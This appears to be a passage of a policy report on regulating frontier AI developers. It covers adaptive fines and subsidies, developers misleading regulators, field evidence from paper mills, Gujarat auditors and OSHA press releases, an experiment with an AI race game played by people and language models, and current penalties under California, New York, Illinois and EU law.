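A regulator that doesn't know the right fine or subsidy can start with a guess, watch how developers respond and revise the rate. This is harder when developers learn slowly, because they may still be adjusting to one rate when the regulator sets the next.

### Fast firms and a slow regulator

Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design*, propose a simple rule for revising rates. In each period, the regulator estimates the external effect of a firm's current behaviour, meaning how much one more unit of it would help or harm everyone else. The regulator then moves its rate part of the way towards that figure:

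new rate = (1 − w) × old rate + w × external effect now observed

Here w is the weight on the new observation. The firms meanwhile adjust to the current rate in whatever way they normally learn.

In the running example, the regulator could set the right refund for safety spending, five-sixths, because it knew how accident damage was split between the developer and outsiders. Suppose it no longer knows the developer's own losses and can only estimate how much external harm another million dollars of safety spending would prevent. That amount is 10 × e^(−x/50) million dollars when the developer spends x million. Without a subsidy, the developer spends $34.7 million, and another million would prevent $5 million of external harm. With a weight of 0.1, the first refund is 0.1 × 5, or 50 cents per dollar.

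If the developer responds immediately, it raises its spending to $69.3 million. Another $1 million would then prevent only $2.5 million of external harm, so the next refund is 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 2.5, or 0.70. The one after that is 0.78, and later refunds move towards 0.833.

Suppose the developer closes only a tenth of the gap between its current spending and its best response in each period. After the first refund it spends $38.1 million, so another million would still prevent $4.7 million of harm. The regulator raises the refund to 0.92 and then to 1.19, more than the full cost of the work. The developer now profits from every dollar it spends on safety, even if the spending achieves nothing. If it can spend at most $200 million, the refund peaks at 1.44 and stays above the full cost for 12 periods. Spending eventually reaches $162 million, well above the right level of $124.2 million.

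| Number of revisions | Developer replies at once, weight 0.1 | Developer closes a tenth of the gap, weight 0.1 | Developer closes a tenth of the gap, weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 1.19 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.28 | 0.44 |

A weight of 0.01 solves the problem. The refund passes 0.833 after 33 revisions, peaks at about 0.86 and then settles back. The drawback is that the refund rises slowly, so the developer is still spending only $46 million after ten revisions.

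### What the method proves and what it requires

Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, prove that if the rates and the firms' behaviour stop changing, the result is the best one for society. Each firm's rate then equals the full effect of its last unit of effort on others, so the firm takes that effect into account. Only one set of rates has this property. The proof assumes that each set of rates leads to a single equilibrium and that society's total cost is strictly convex, which gives it a single lowest point.

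For the rates to reach the right level, firms must also settle into equilibrium whenever the rates stay fixed, and the rates must approach the right ones if firms respond fully to each revision. The regulator's weight must shrink over time, and faster than the firms' own adjustment steps, so that firms eventually face an almost constant rate. The example uses constant weights to illustrate the idea, so the proof does not cover it.

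The firms can otherwise learn in any way, but assuming a single equilibrium excludes some industries. For instance, developers that imitate one another in a race could end up all safe or all unsafe under the same fine.

In general, the regulator needs to know a firm's marginal cost at its current behaviour, not its whole cost curve. When a firm's private costs affect nobody else, as in the running example, the regulator needs to know only the marginal external harm.

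Even the effect of extra safety spending on accident risk is hard to observe in AI. When the developer spends $34.7 million, another million lowers the chance of an accident from 5% to 4.9%. The regulator would need records of nearly 100,000 releases at each level of spending before random variation shrank to the size of this difference, so it would have to rely on tests and expert judgement instead. Random errors in these estimates do not stop the rates from converging to the right values, but a consistent bias does. If the regulator always overestimated the external effect by 50%, it would end up with a refund of 0.88, and the developer would spend $142 million on safety.

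*Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) offers a method that uses no information about individual firms' costs. The regulator raises the refund as long as another dollar of safety work would save society more than a dollar, and lowers it otherwise. To do this, the regulator must know how much another dollar of safety work would change society's total cost, which in the running example includes the developer's own accident losses. The method is most useful when the regulator's goal depends only on what firms do, such as reaching a particular level of security.

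The regulator must again adjust more slowly than the firms. It must also know a range of rates that contains the right one, and it skips any revision that would take the rate outside that range. In the running example, a similar ceiling at 90% of the cost of safety work would have kept the regulator from paying more than the work cost.

### Announcing a formula instead of a rate

A regulator can avoid repeated revisions by announcing a formula that links the payment to current behaviour. William Sandholm's *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing* develops this approach for road tolls. The planner sets the toll for each route equal to the delay that one more driver currently causes everyone else, so the toll rises and falls with traffic.

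A planner who varies a toll with traffic needs to know only how traffic causes delays, whereas setting a fixed Pigouvian toll requires knowing how many people should be driving, which depends on how much each person values the trip. Sandholm (2004), in *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation*, proves that such variable prices lead a large population to efficient behaviour under a wide range of learning processes. People can get there without calculating an equilibrium, as long as they tend to move towards choices that currently leave them better off and don't all stop while some could still gain by switching.

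The proof works because the toll makes each person's gain from switching equal to society's gain. Changes in behavior that tend to raise individual payoffs therefore also raise total welfare, until it reaches a maximum. Sandholm adds a condition, concavity, which ensures that the population can't get stuck at a local maximum below the highest possible welfare. Models of traffic and pollution satisfy this condition. The result also extends to harm suffered by outsiders.

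*An Evolutionary Approach to Pollution Control in Competitive Markets* (Lahkar and Ramani, 2021) applies the method where firms know their production costs but the regulator does not. The regulator taxes each firm according to the damage its current output causes. To do this, the regulator needs to know only that output and its external cost, whereas a regulator offering a menu of contracts has to get firms to reveal their production costs.

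The earlier charge for risk at release is such a formula. It equals 500 × e^(−x/50) million dollars, so it falls automatically as the developer's safety spending, x, rises. A developer that closes a tenth of the gap in each period would spend $93 million after ten periods, about twice as much as under the cautious refund. The charge cannot overshoot because the regulator never revises the formula, but it still depends on the regulator's estimate of the risk.

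These results assume so many small participants that none can noticeably influence the price, but a frontier developer is large enough to do so. *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2005) studies a finite group whose members usually choose the option with the highest payoff but occasionally make mistakes. It also allows several equilibria, as when each company wants to use the same technical standard as the others and all of them may be stuck with a poor one. Mistakes eventually move the group out of an inferior equilibrium, and if they are rare, behaviour is efficient in most periods of a long enough history. But when mistakes are rare, the group also takes a long time to escape, which is a serious drawback if an accident could happen in the meantime.

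### Estimating developers' costs from their replies

A regulator can also try to estimate firms' costs by changing its rates and recording how firms respond. Suppose it knows that a developer's spending follows a curve of the form x = a × ln(b/(1 − s)), where s is the refund, but doesn't know a or b. The developer spends $34.7 million with no refund and $69.3 million with a refund of one half. From these two amounts, the regulator can calculate that a is 50 and b is 2. It can then predict the response to any refund and move directly to a refund of five-sixths.

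Real replies contain random variation, so two are not enough. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) alternates between probing rates, which the regulator sets to learn, and the rates that look best on current estimates. Probing is necessary because a regulator that never changes its rate sees only one point on the firm's response curve. The drawback is that the regulator deliberately sets rates it believes are wrong.

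Regret measures this cost by comparing the regulator's results with those of a regulator that knew every firm's costs from the start. A method has "no regret" if its average regret per period tends to zero. Under the method of Vasileiou and colleagues, the error in the estimated costs shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of time, so halving it takes four times as many periods. Their squared measure of regret grows more slowly than time, so its average tends to zero.

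*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) extends this line of work to settings where today's actions change tomorrow's conditions. AI safety is such a setting, because a technique that a developer discovers this year can make safety work cheaper for years. The regulator has to plan a sequence of rates, because the best rate for this year may not have the best effect on later years.

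### Developers that mislead the regulator

These methods assume that a firm responds to the current rate without considering how its response will affect the next one. But a developer that knows how the regulator revises its rates can gain by keeping its spending low, because the regulator raises the refund to correct low spending. Suppose the first refund is 0.50 and the regulator uses a weight of 0.1. The developer would minimize its costs this period by spending $69.3 million. If it stays at $34.7 million instead, its costs this period are $7.7 million higher, but the regulator raises the next refund to 0.95 rather than 0.70, which saves the developer $31.7 million in the following period.

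A similar problem arises when the regulator tightens a standard every time a developer exceeds it. Economists use the term "ratchet effect" for when a firm holds back to avoid a stricter rule later. A developer that finds a cheap way to make its models safer may keep quiet about it, or not use it at all, if showing what it can do would raise next year's requirement.

The ratchet effect can also make a menu of contracts fail. In the earlier example of hidden costs, a low-cost developer chose from the menu to do 50 units of safety work for $80 million, making a profit of $30 million. This choice reveals its costs, so the next year the regulator would offer only $50 million for the same work, leaving no profit. If the developer instead takes the contract meant for high-cost developers, it makes the same $30 million this year. The regulator then believes the developer's costs are high and offers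 it $80 million for 40 units next year, and the developer makes a profit of $40 million.

To make up for this, the regulator would have to pay $120 million for 50 units in the first year. That work costs a high-cost developer only $100 million, so it would take the contract too, keep the $20 million difference and leave the programme a year later. The regulator would pay more and still not learn which developers have low costs. It would do better to commit to offering the original menu every year, even though the low-cost developer would then keep its $30 million profit each time.

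Another remedy is to wait before using what a developer reveals. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, show that delay limits how much a firm is willing to sacrifice now to mislead the regulator. If the firm values each period's payoff at a fraction γ of the previous period's, and the regulator ignores each response for D periods, the sacrifice is at most

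γ^D ÷ (1 − γ)

as a share of the most the firm could earn in one period. If γ is 0.5, a delay of five periods reduces this limit to about 6%. If γ is 0.9, it takes 44 periods to bring the limit below 10%. When a period is a year, delay therefore works on a company desperate for money this year but hardly at all on a patient one. The regulator also learns more slowly while it waits.

Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, calculate how much a firm's manipulation can add to a regulator's loss. In their model, the regulator estimates a single fact known only to the firm from noisy observations of the firm's behaviour. The firm knows the estimation method and can distort its behaviour up to a fixed budget. Without manipulation, the regulator's total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of periods, so its average loss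 tends to zero. The worst-case loss under manipulation grows in proportion to the budget once the budget is large enough. If the firm can distort its behaviour by the same amount in every period, no estimation method brings the average loss to zero.

A simple averaging method achieves the best possible rate of growth without the regulator having to know the firm's budget. Güçlü and colleagues also find that a little manipulation can help a regulator whose method is already biased. In their example, the regulator's estimate is on average less than half the true value, and the firm wants to raise it. A slight distortion by the firm reduces the regulator's average loss by about 0.3%, but a larger one increases it by about 6%. The benefit is too small and uncertain for a regulator to rely on, and the regulator could correct the bias itself.

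### Clear rules and the edge of the law

Firms can also learn the rule itself. Some governments are interested in writing rules as computer code so that companies can check automatically whether they comply. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) uses a simulation to test whether such code also makes it easier for firms to find the riskiest behaviour the law allows.

Each simulated market has 80 firms and runs for 240 periods. The firms choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the law requires to breaking it openly. They learn by trial and error which strategies pay, and they copy profitable competitors. Each set of rules was run 30 times, and the outcome measured was the share of firms whose actual risk was just inside the legal limit. The table gives averages for the last 30% of the periods.

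| Rules | Share of firms just inside the limit | Harm to consumers (index) | Amount of rule change (index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, never revised | 0.367 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Machine-readable, never revised | 0.411 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Machine-readable, with ordinary updating | 0.409 | 0.194 | 0.244 |
| Machine-readable, revised by a learning algorithm | 0.382 | 0.183 | 3.111 |
| Machine-readable, with updating, outcome checks and random audits | 0.380 | 0.177 | 0.200 |

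Machine-readable rules increased clustering near the limit, and harm rose with it. The regulator's measurements exaggerated the change, showing clustering rising from 0.281 to 0.403, in part because clearer rules also made the measurements more precise. A regulator that introduces such rules may therefore see a sharp rise in gaming partly because it can better detect what firms were already doing.

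Ordinary updating, in which the regulator changes the limit and the audit rate when harm or clustering rises, reduced harm by 4% but had no clear effect on clustering. Many firms moved to the new limit. A regulator that used a learning algorithm did better on both measures, but it changed the rules far more than any other regulator.

The most successful design in He's study combined updating with random variation in who gets audited and a check on outcomes, which triggers a review when there are signs of harm even if the firm has complied with the written rule. The expected number of audits was the same as before. Removing the outcome check raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random audits raised it only to 0.179. Increasing the number of audits by a third, without either feature, left harm at 0.196. The outcome check therefore reduced harm much more than the random audits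 did, but it depends on the regulator noticing harm soon enough to act, which is difficult for rare AI disasters.

Even this design only brought harm back to roughly its level under ambiguous rules. Vague rules can lead to inconsistent advice and to mistakes by firms that want to comply, so this result isn't a good argument for them. It does suggest that a regulator should add outcome checks when it makes a rule more precise, instead of waiting for firms to find the limits of what it allows. He recommends that these checks lead to a review rather than automatic liability, and that regulators choose whom to inspect at random but never randomize what the law requires.

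He chose the costs and harms of each strategy to show the mechanism and did not estimate them from a real industry, so the size of the effects is weak evidence about AI developers. The clustering is plausible, since Chinese companies relabelled ordinary costs to reach a research threshold. But the measured improvement in clustering depends on how wide a band He counts as "just inside the limit", and it disappears when that band is nearly twice as wide.

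### Adaptation and predictability

Frequent revision also discourages investments that take years to pay off. Suppose a developer can spend $30 million on a secure facility that would reduce its charges by $4 million a year indefinitely. At an interest rate of 10%, those savings are worth $40 million today, for a net gain of $10 million.

Now suppose the regulator will revise the charge in a year and is equally likely to double it or abolish it. The expected savings are still worth $40 million. But by waiting and building only if the charge doubles, the developer can expect to gain $22.7 million in today's money. It therefore postpones the facility, and its models remain less secure for at least another year. Maheshwari and colleagues also warn that frequent changes can destabilise a system and discourage participation.

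Revising rates slowly therefore helps with three of the problems in this section. It gives developers time to finish adjusting, makes misleading the regulator less profitable and lets companies plan. But AI changes quickly, which is a reason to revise rates faster. The proof by Maheshwari and colleagues assumes that costs and harms stay the same while the rates approach their target. The cautious refund took 33 revisions to reach the right level, which is almost three years with monthly revisions and 33 years with annual ones. By then, the developer would be selling different models with different risks.

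A published formula lets a regulator respond to new risks without constantly changing the law. If the charge is proportional to assessed risk, a developer whose next model is twice as dangerous pays twice as much under the same rule, and can predict this before it starts building. The regulator can then revise the formula on fixed dates and limit the size of each change. This works less well when the regulator discovers a danger that the formula leaves out, because developers would have no financial reason to deal with it until the next revision.

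How long the regulator should wait between revisions depends on how long developers take to adjust, and none of these papers tests its method on AI developers. The regulator could first measure the adjustment time by changing a refund once and recording safety spending every quarter until spending levels off. A developer that expects the measurement to influence later rates may still delay its response on purpose, so the regulator would have to commit in advance to a minimum period without changes.

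## How have firms and experimental subjects responded to penalties?

Most of the predictions so far come from models built on assumptions about how developers react. Regulators of paper mills, refineries and factories have years of records of how companies reacted to fines, inspections and bad publicity. None of those companies built AI, but they faced a similar choice between paying for prevention and risking a penalty.

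### One fine and many paper mills

A regulator that fines one company may also change what the others expect. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, tested this on 217 large American pulp and paper mills, which had to report their water pollution every month. Between 1988 and 1996 the mills violated their limits 423 times, but the authorities imposed only 24 fines. The average fine was $48,000, so the mills paid about $2,700 per violation.

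In the year after one of these small fines, the chance of a violation fell by about two thirds across the state. The fined mill responded hardly more than its neighbours, so almost all of the deterrence came from what every mill learned about the regulator from the fine. The effect faded to about 27% in the second year.

The size of the fine mattered much less. A fine that was 1% larger reduced violations by a further 0.11%, so doubling a fine would cut them by only about 7%. Formal warnings and orders that cost the mill no money had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection reduced violations much less than an extra fine did. This fits the earlier calculation, in which imitators learned from frequent fines but not from rare, enormous ones. But mills that calculate rather than imitate could behave the same way, because a fine against a neighbour is also good evidence that the regulator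 is willing to punish.

Only eight of the 23 authorities imposed any fines, and they did not choose the dates at random. A state that had decided to enforce its rules more strictly may have put pressure on its mills in other ways at the same time. The mills also measured their own pollution, so Shimshack and Ward checked for cheating by testing whether mills reported more pollution when an inspector was present. They found no significant difference.

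### Penalties that escalate

The mills complied in most months even though violations cost them so little. Winston Harrington had already offered an explanation for such behaviour in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988). In his model, the regulator treats companies according to their records, and a company complies partly to avoid closer attention later.

Suppose compliance costs a company $10 million a year and the law caps the fine at $5 million. Even if inspectors came every year, the company would rather pay the fine than comply. Now suppose the regulator keeps two lists. On the ordinary list, a company has a 20% chance of an inspection each year. If the inspector finds a violation, the company pays nothing but moves to a watch list, where the chance is 80%. A company on the watch list pays $5 million if an inspector finds another violation, and returns to the ordinary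 list if the inspector finds that it complies.

A company that keeps breaking the rule while on the watch list pays an average of $4 million a year in fines. If it complies there instead, it soon returns to the ordinary list. It then spends one year in five on the watch list over the long run, so compliance costs it an average of $2 million a year. The company therefore complies while on the watch list, even though the fine is only half the cost of a year's compliance. The regulator collects no fines and inspects about a third of companies each year.

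The drawback is that the company still breaks the rule four years out of five. The approach also depends on the company caring enough about the future. If a dollar next year is worth less than 75 cents to the company today, it will stay on the watch list and pay the fines.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces the Clean Air Act in a similar way. It labels serious and repeat offenders "high priority violators" and fines them about 13 times as much on average as ordinary violators, although their pollution does only about twice as much damage. In 2011, for example, a wrongly closed valve at a Texas oil refinery caused a leak of benzene and other pollutants, and the refinery received the label. The next year, it received double the usual fine for a smaller release. The refinery lost the label in 2013, after two investments in pollution control.

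Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, used seven years of records to estimate the burden that investments, fines and the label itself place on plants. They then simulated other policies to measure the effect of this escalation. If every violator faced the same fines and total fines stayed constant, pollution damage would rise by 164%. To keep damage at its current level without escalation, the EPA would have to collect 519% more in fines.

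In the working-paper version of *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018) found that escalation matters much more when plants' costs differ. Removing escalation while keeping total fines constant raised the share of high priority violators from 1.4% to 4.8% when they assumed that all plants had the same costs, and from 1.3% to 30.1% when they allowed costs to differ. Escalation lets a regulator reserve large fines for plants that do not respond to small ones, without having to know the plants' costs beforehand.

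Making escalation steeper by doubling the fines for high priority violators would reduce pollution damage by only about 3%. A Pigouvian fine, equal to the full damage, would reduce it by 13%, but average fines would be about 180 times as high. A regulator may reasonably prefer escalation to Pigouvian fines if large fines are hard to impose because companies fight them in court or lobby against them.

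These results depend on a model of how plants plan ahead, and nobody has tried the alternative policies. The estimates do suggest that small fines can work partly because each dollar of fines may cost a plant over two dollars, once it counts lawyers and damage to its reputation. By these estimates, a plant treats an investment in pollution control as equivalent to a fine of about $480,000, while such investments cost an average of $1.1 million or more in survey data.

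### Auditors and inspectors in Gujarat

How well a penalty for missing a standard works depends on how accurately compliance is measured. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants to test what would happen if auditors no longer depended on the plants they audited.

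About half of the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also had independent staff repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did. The new auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of these effects came from random assignment, central payment or the repeated measurements.

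Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan also tested the effect of more inspections in an experiment with 960 plants, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). The regulator doubled its inspection rate for half of the plants and chose the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly more often than the others.

One reason was that inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on the random visits than on the visits they chose themselves. Without the experiment, half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The researchers estimate that inspections targeted this way reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

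This complicates the case for random audits, which helped a little in He's simulation of firms gaming the rules. Random audits are useful when a regulator doesn't know which companies to inspect or when companies can predict its visits. Once inspectors know which companies are most dangerous, a mostly random schedule wastes their time. An AI regulator could start with more random audits and shift towards targeted ones as it learns where the risks are.

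### Publicity as a penalty

In 2009 the US workplace-safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, began issuing press releases about employers with serious violations. Its offices generally issued them only when the penalties reached a cut-off, usually $40,000. An employer with penalties of $41,000 is much like one with penalties of $39,000, so any later difference between them was probably due to the press release.

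Matthew Johnson used this cut-off in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) to study how other workplaces reacted. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Injuries fell too, which makes it unlikely that employers had only become better at hiding violations. Johnson estimates that the regulator would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

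Like the paper mills, these companies responded to what happened to a neighbour. The evidence suggests that these employers mainly worried about how their own workers would react. Publicity might also work on AI developers, which compete for scarce researchers, many of whom care about safety. But factory workers have a personal stake in workplace safety, whereas an AI accident may mostly harm strangers.

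### When a fine becomes a price

The best-known evidence that a fine can backfire comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of late pick-ups at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels, then less than $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents at these centres roughly doubled over the following weeks, with no such rise at the other four. When the fine ended after 12 weeks, lateness stayed at the higher level.

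One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest another explanation. Before the fine, parents didn't know what the centre might do to someone who was often late, and they inferred from the small fine that the worst consequence was mild. If so, the parents were learning about the enforcer, as the paper mills did, but they learned that it was lenient.

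Later work gives reason to doubt that this result is general. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) reviewed 50 experiments and found that incentives often weaken people's moral motives but sometimes strengthen them. After Ireland introduced a 15-cent charge for plastic shopping bags in 2002, shoppers cut their use of them by about 90%, according to *The Most Popular Tax in Europe?* (Convery, McDonnell and Ferreira, 2007).

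The Haifa study also covered only six fined centres in one city, and the fine was tiny. Gneezy and Rustichini's *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000) reports another experiment, in which students who earned a trivial amount for each correct answer did worse than students who earned nothing, but those who earned more did better than both groups. A larger fine might likewise have made parents more punctual.

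The paper mills are a better guide to how companies respond than the day-care centres, because mill managers were weighing business costs and even modest fines improved their behaviour. The day-care result still matters for staff who do safety work because they believe in it. If a company's lawyers start to treat a small fine as the price of skipping a test, those staff may no longer be able to persuade the company that skipping it is wrong. A trivial first fine could also convince AI developers that they have little to fear from the regulator.

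### People in an AI race

Field studies of fines rarely involve a race for one large prize. Fernández Domingos and Han created such a race in an online experiment, which 340 people completed. Each player represented a company and competed against one other player. In every round, each chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps.

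Unsafe development also earned more in each round. Against a safe rival, it earned 2.4 points and safe development earned 1. Against an unsafe rival, the figures were 2 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

Only the winner of a race could suffer a setback, which meant losing all the points earned in that race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Under the 60% cap, a winner who had always chosen unsafe development had a 60% chance of a setback.

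The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, against a rival that always worked safely.

| Player's choices | Expected points, 10% cap | Expected points, 60% cap | Expected points, 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Unsafe once | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| Always unsafe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |

Cutting corners in every round is a bad idea under the two higher caps, but doing it once is very profitable under all three. A single unsafe round wins the race, and even under the 90% cap it creates only a 10% chance of a setback. A penalty that grows in proportion to misconduct may therefore fail to prevent the first unsafe round when a tiny lead wins the whole prize.

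The players' choices changed little with the cap. They chose unsafe development in 64.0% of decisions after the first round under the 10% cap, 55.8% under the 60% cap and 56.4% under the 90% cap. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the two higher caps before collecting data, and they found no significant difference. Players' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice of gambles before the race, did not predict their behaviour.

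The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. It cut corners about eight percentage points more often than the other two groups, but 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% in the others. The difference is no longer statistically significant after accounting for nationality and for the influence that paired players have on each other.

The rival's previous move was a much better predictor. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had done so. A player with a 50% chance of choosing it after a safe move by the rival would have about a 70% chance after an unsafe one. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it cannot prove that the rival's last move caused the response, because both players had been reacting to each other since the start.

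Despite its title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* provides stronger evidence that people copy a rival's carelessness than that falling behind makes them careless. When both players had just worked safely, players who were further ahead cut corners less often, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just cut corners while their rival worked safely, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

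### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (August 2026) had seven language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, play the same two-player game under the same three caps. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%.

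The next table compares people with the five models for which Pham and colleagues give rates at each cap. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | Unsafe choices, 10% cap | Unsafe choices, 60% cap | Unsafe choices, 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
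| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models responded to the size of the risk much more than people did. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, cutting corners in nearly every decision under the lowest cap and in almost none under the highest. GPT-5-nano was cautious at every level of risk.

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average but did not play like a person. When Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next choice, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the program's predictive information for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. People also varied much more. The researchers sorted the races into 11 patterns of play, and people's races covered all 11, while Claude Opus 5's covered two.

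Changing a one-sentence description of the fictional executive's attitude to risk from the most cautious version to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Someone could therefore get the models to predict either that a penalty would work or that it would fail by changing the description.

The models may not have understood the game either. Pham and colleagues tested a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected earnings 17% of the time. Stronger models would probably do better, but without the same test nobody can tell whether their choices came from calculation. A regulator shouldn't use language models as stand-ins for companies when setting a fine.

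Neither experiment tested a fine. The setback resembles an expected penalty because cutting corners makes a loss more likely, but it can occur without anyone having to detect or prove the misconduct. Players who lose the race don't face the setback, but a regulator could fine a developer that cut corners and lost. The game harms nobody outside it, so it cannot show whether players would take more care to protect others. A direct test would keep the race the same and add an inspector who fines some of the players who cut corners.

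### What carries over to AI developers

There is good field evidence that companies respond to penalties that authorities actually impose, and that they learn from penalties against other companies. Frontier AI developers watch one another closely, so they would almost certainly notice a fine against one of them.

An AI regulator would find it harder to sustain that effect. The deterrent effect of a fine on the paper mills had more than halved by the second year, so a regulator may need a new case almost every year. Nearly half of the 217 mills broke a limit at least once, which gave the authorities many opportunities to impose fines. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so several years could pass without a case strong enough to punish. Including the many smaller firms that adapt AI models would produce more cases, but a large developer might not see a fine against a small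 firm as a warning.

The sizes of these fines do not carry over to AI developers. A $48,000 fine could matter to a paper mill because preventing a violation was fairly cheap and exceeding a limit for a month did not win control of the paper market. An AI developer that cuts corners may win a very large prize. None of the field studies involved a company with as much money or as much to gain as a leading AI developer.

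Escalating penalties also deter less in a race. The company in the watch-list example stops complying if a dollar next year is worth less than 75 cents to it today. A developer would discount the future at least that heavily if it saw a 30% chance each year that the race would be over and old penalties would no longer matter. Escalation is more promising for routine duties that will still apply after the race, such as reporting incidents and protecting models from theft.

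Laboratories have established methods for measuring particulates, yet Gujarat's auditors still reported false results when the plants they audited paid them. Tests of AI safety are much less mature, so an auditor who wanted to please a developer could more easily choose a test that made its system look safe. The case for paying auditors from a central fund and repeating some of their work is therefore at least as strong for AI as it was for factories.

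The field studies also measured events common enough that researchers could see within a year or two whether mills broke their limits less often or fewer workers got hurt. No comparable study can show whether a penalty prevents a catastrophe that might happen once in several decades. A fine for skipping a required test may well lead developers to run it, but safety research would have to determine whether the test makes a catastrophe less likely.

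## How do the penalties AI developers face today measure up?

California and the European Union can already fine the developers of the most capable AI models for breaking safety rules. New York and Illinois will be able to do so from January 2027. The three state laws cap most fines at $1 million or $3 million and mainly punish developers for failing to publish a document, report an incident or keep their own promises.

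### Four laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year counts as a large frontier developer and must also publish and follow a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework. It must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks when it releases a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

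California requires every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. But the state's penalty clause, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident breaks the law without risking this penalty.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds and imposes similar duties, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July, adds a yearly independent audit. Large developers can be fined for not getting one, the National Law Review reports, though the audits and safety plans become compulsory only in 2028.

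The EU's AI Act covers all providers of general-purpose models and has stricter rules for models that pose "systemic risk", which normally means those trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal.

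| Law | Fines possible from | Who can be fined | Maximum | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Large frontier developers | $1 million per violation | Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028 | Large frontier developers | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General |
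| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

New York and Illinois also have a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for registration problems, such as false information in a developer's disclosure statement.

### How large the fines are for a developer

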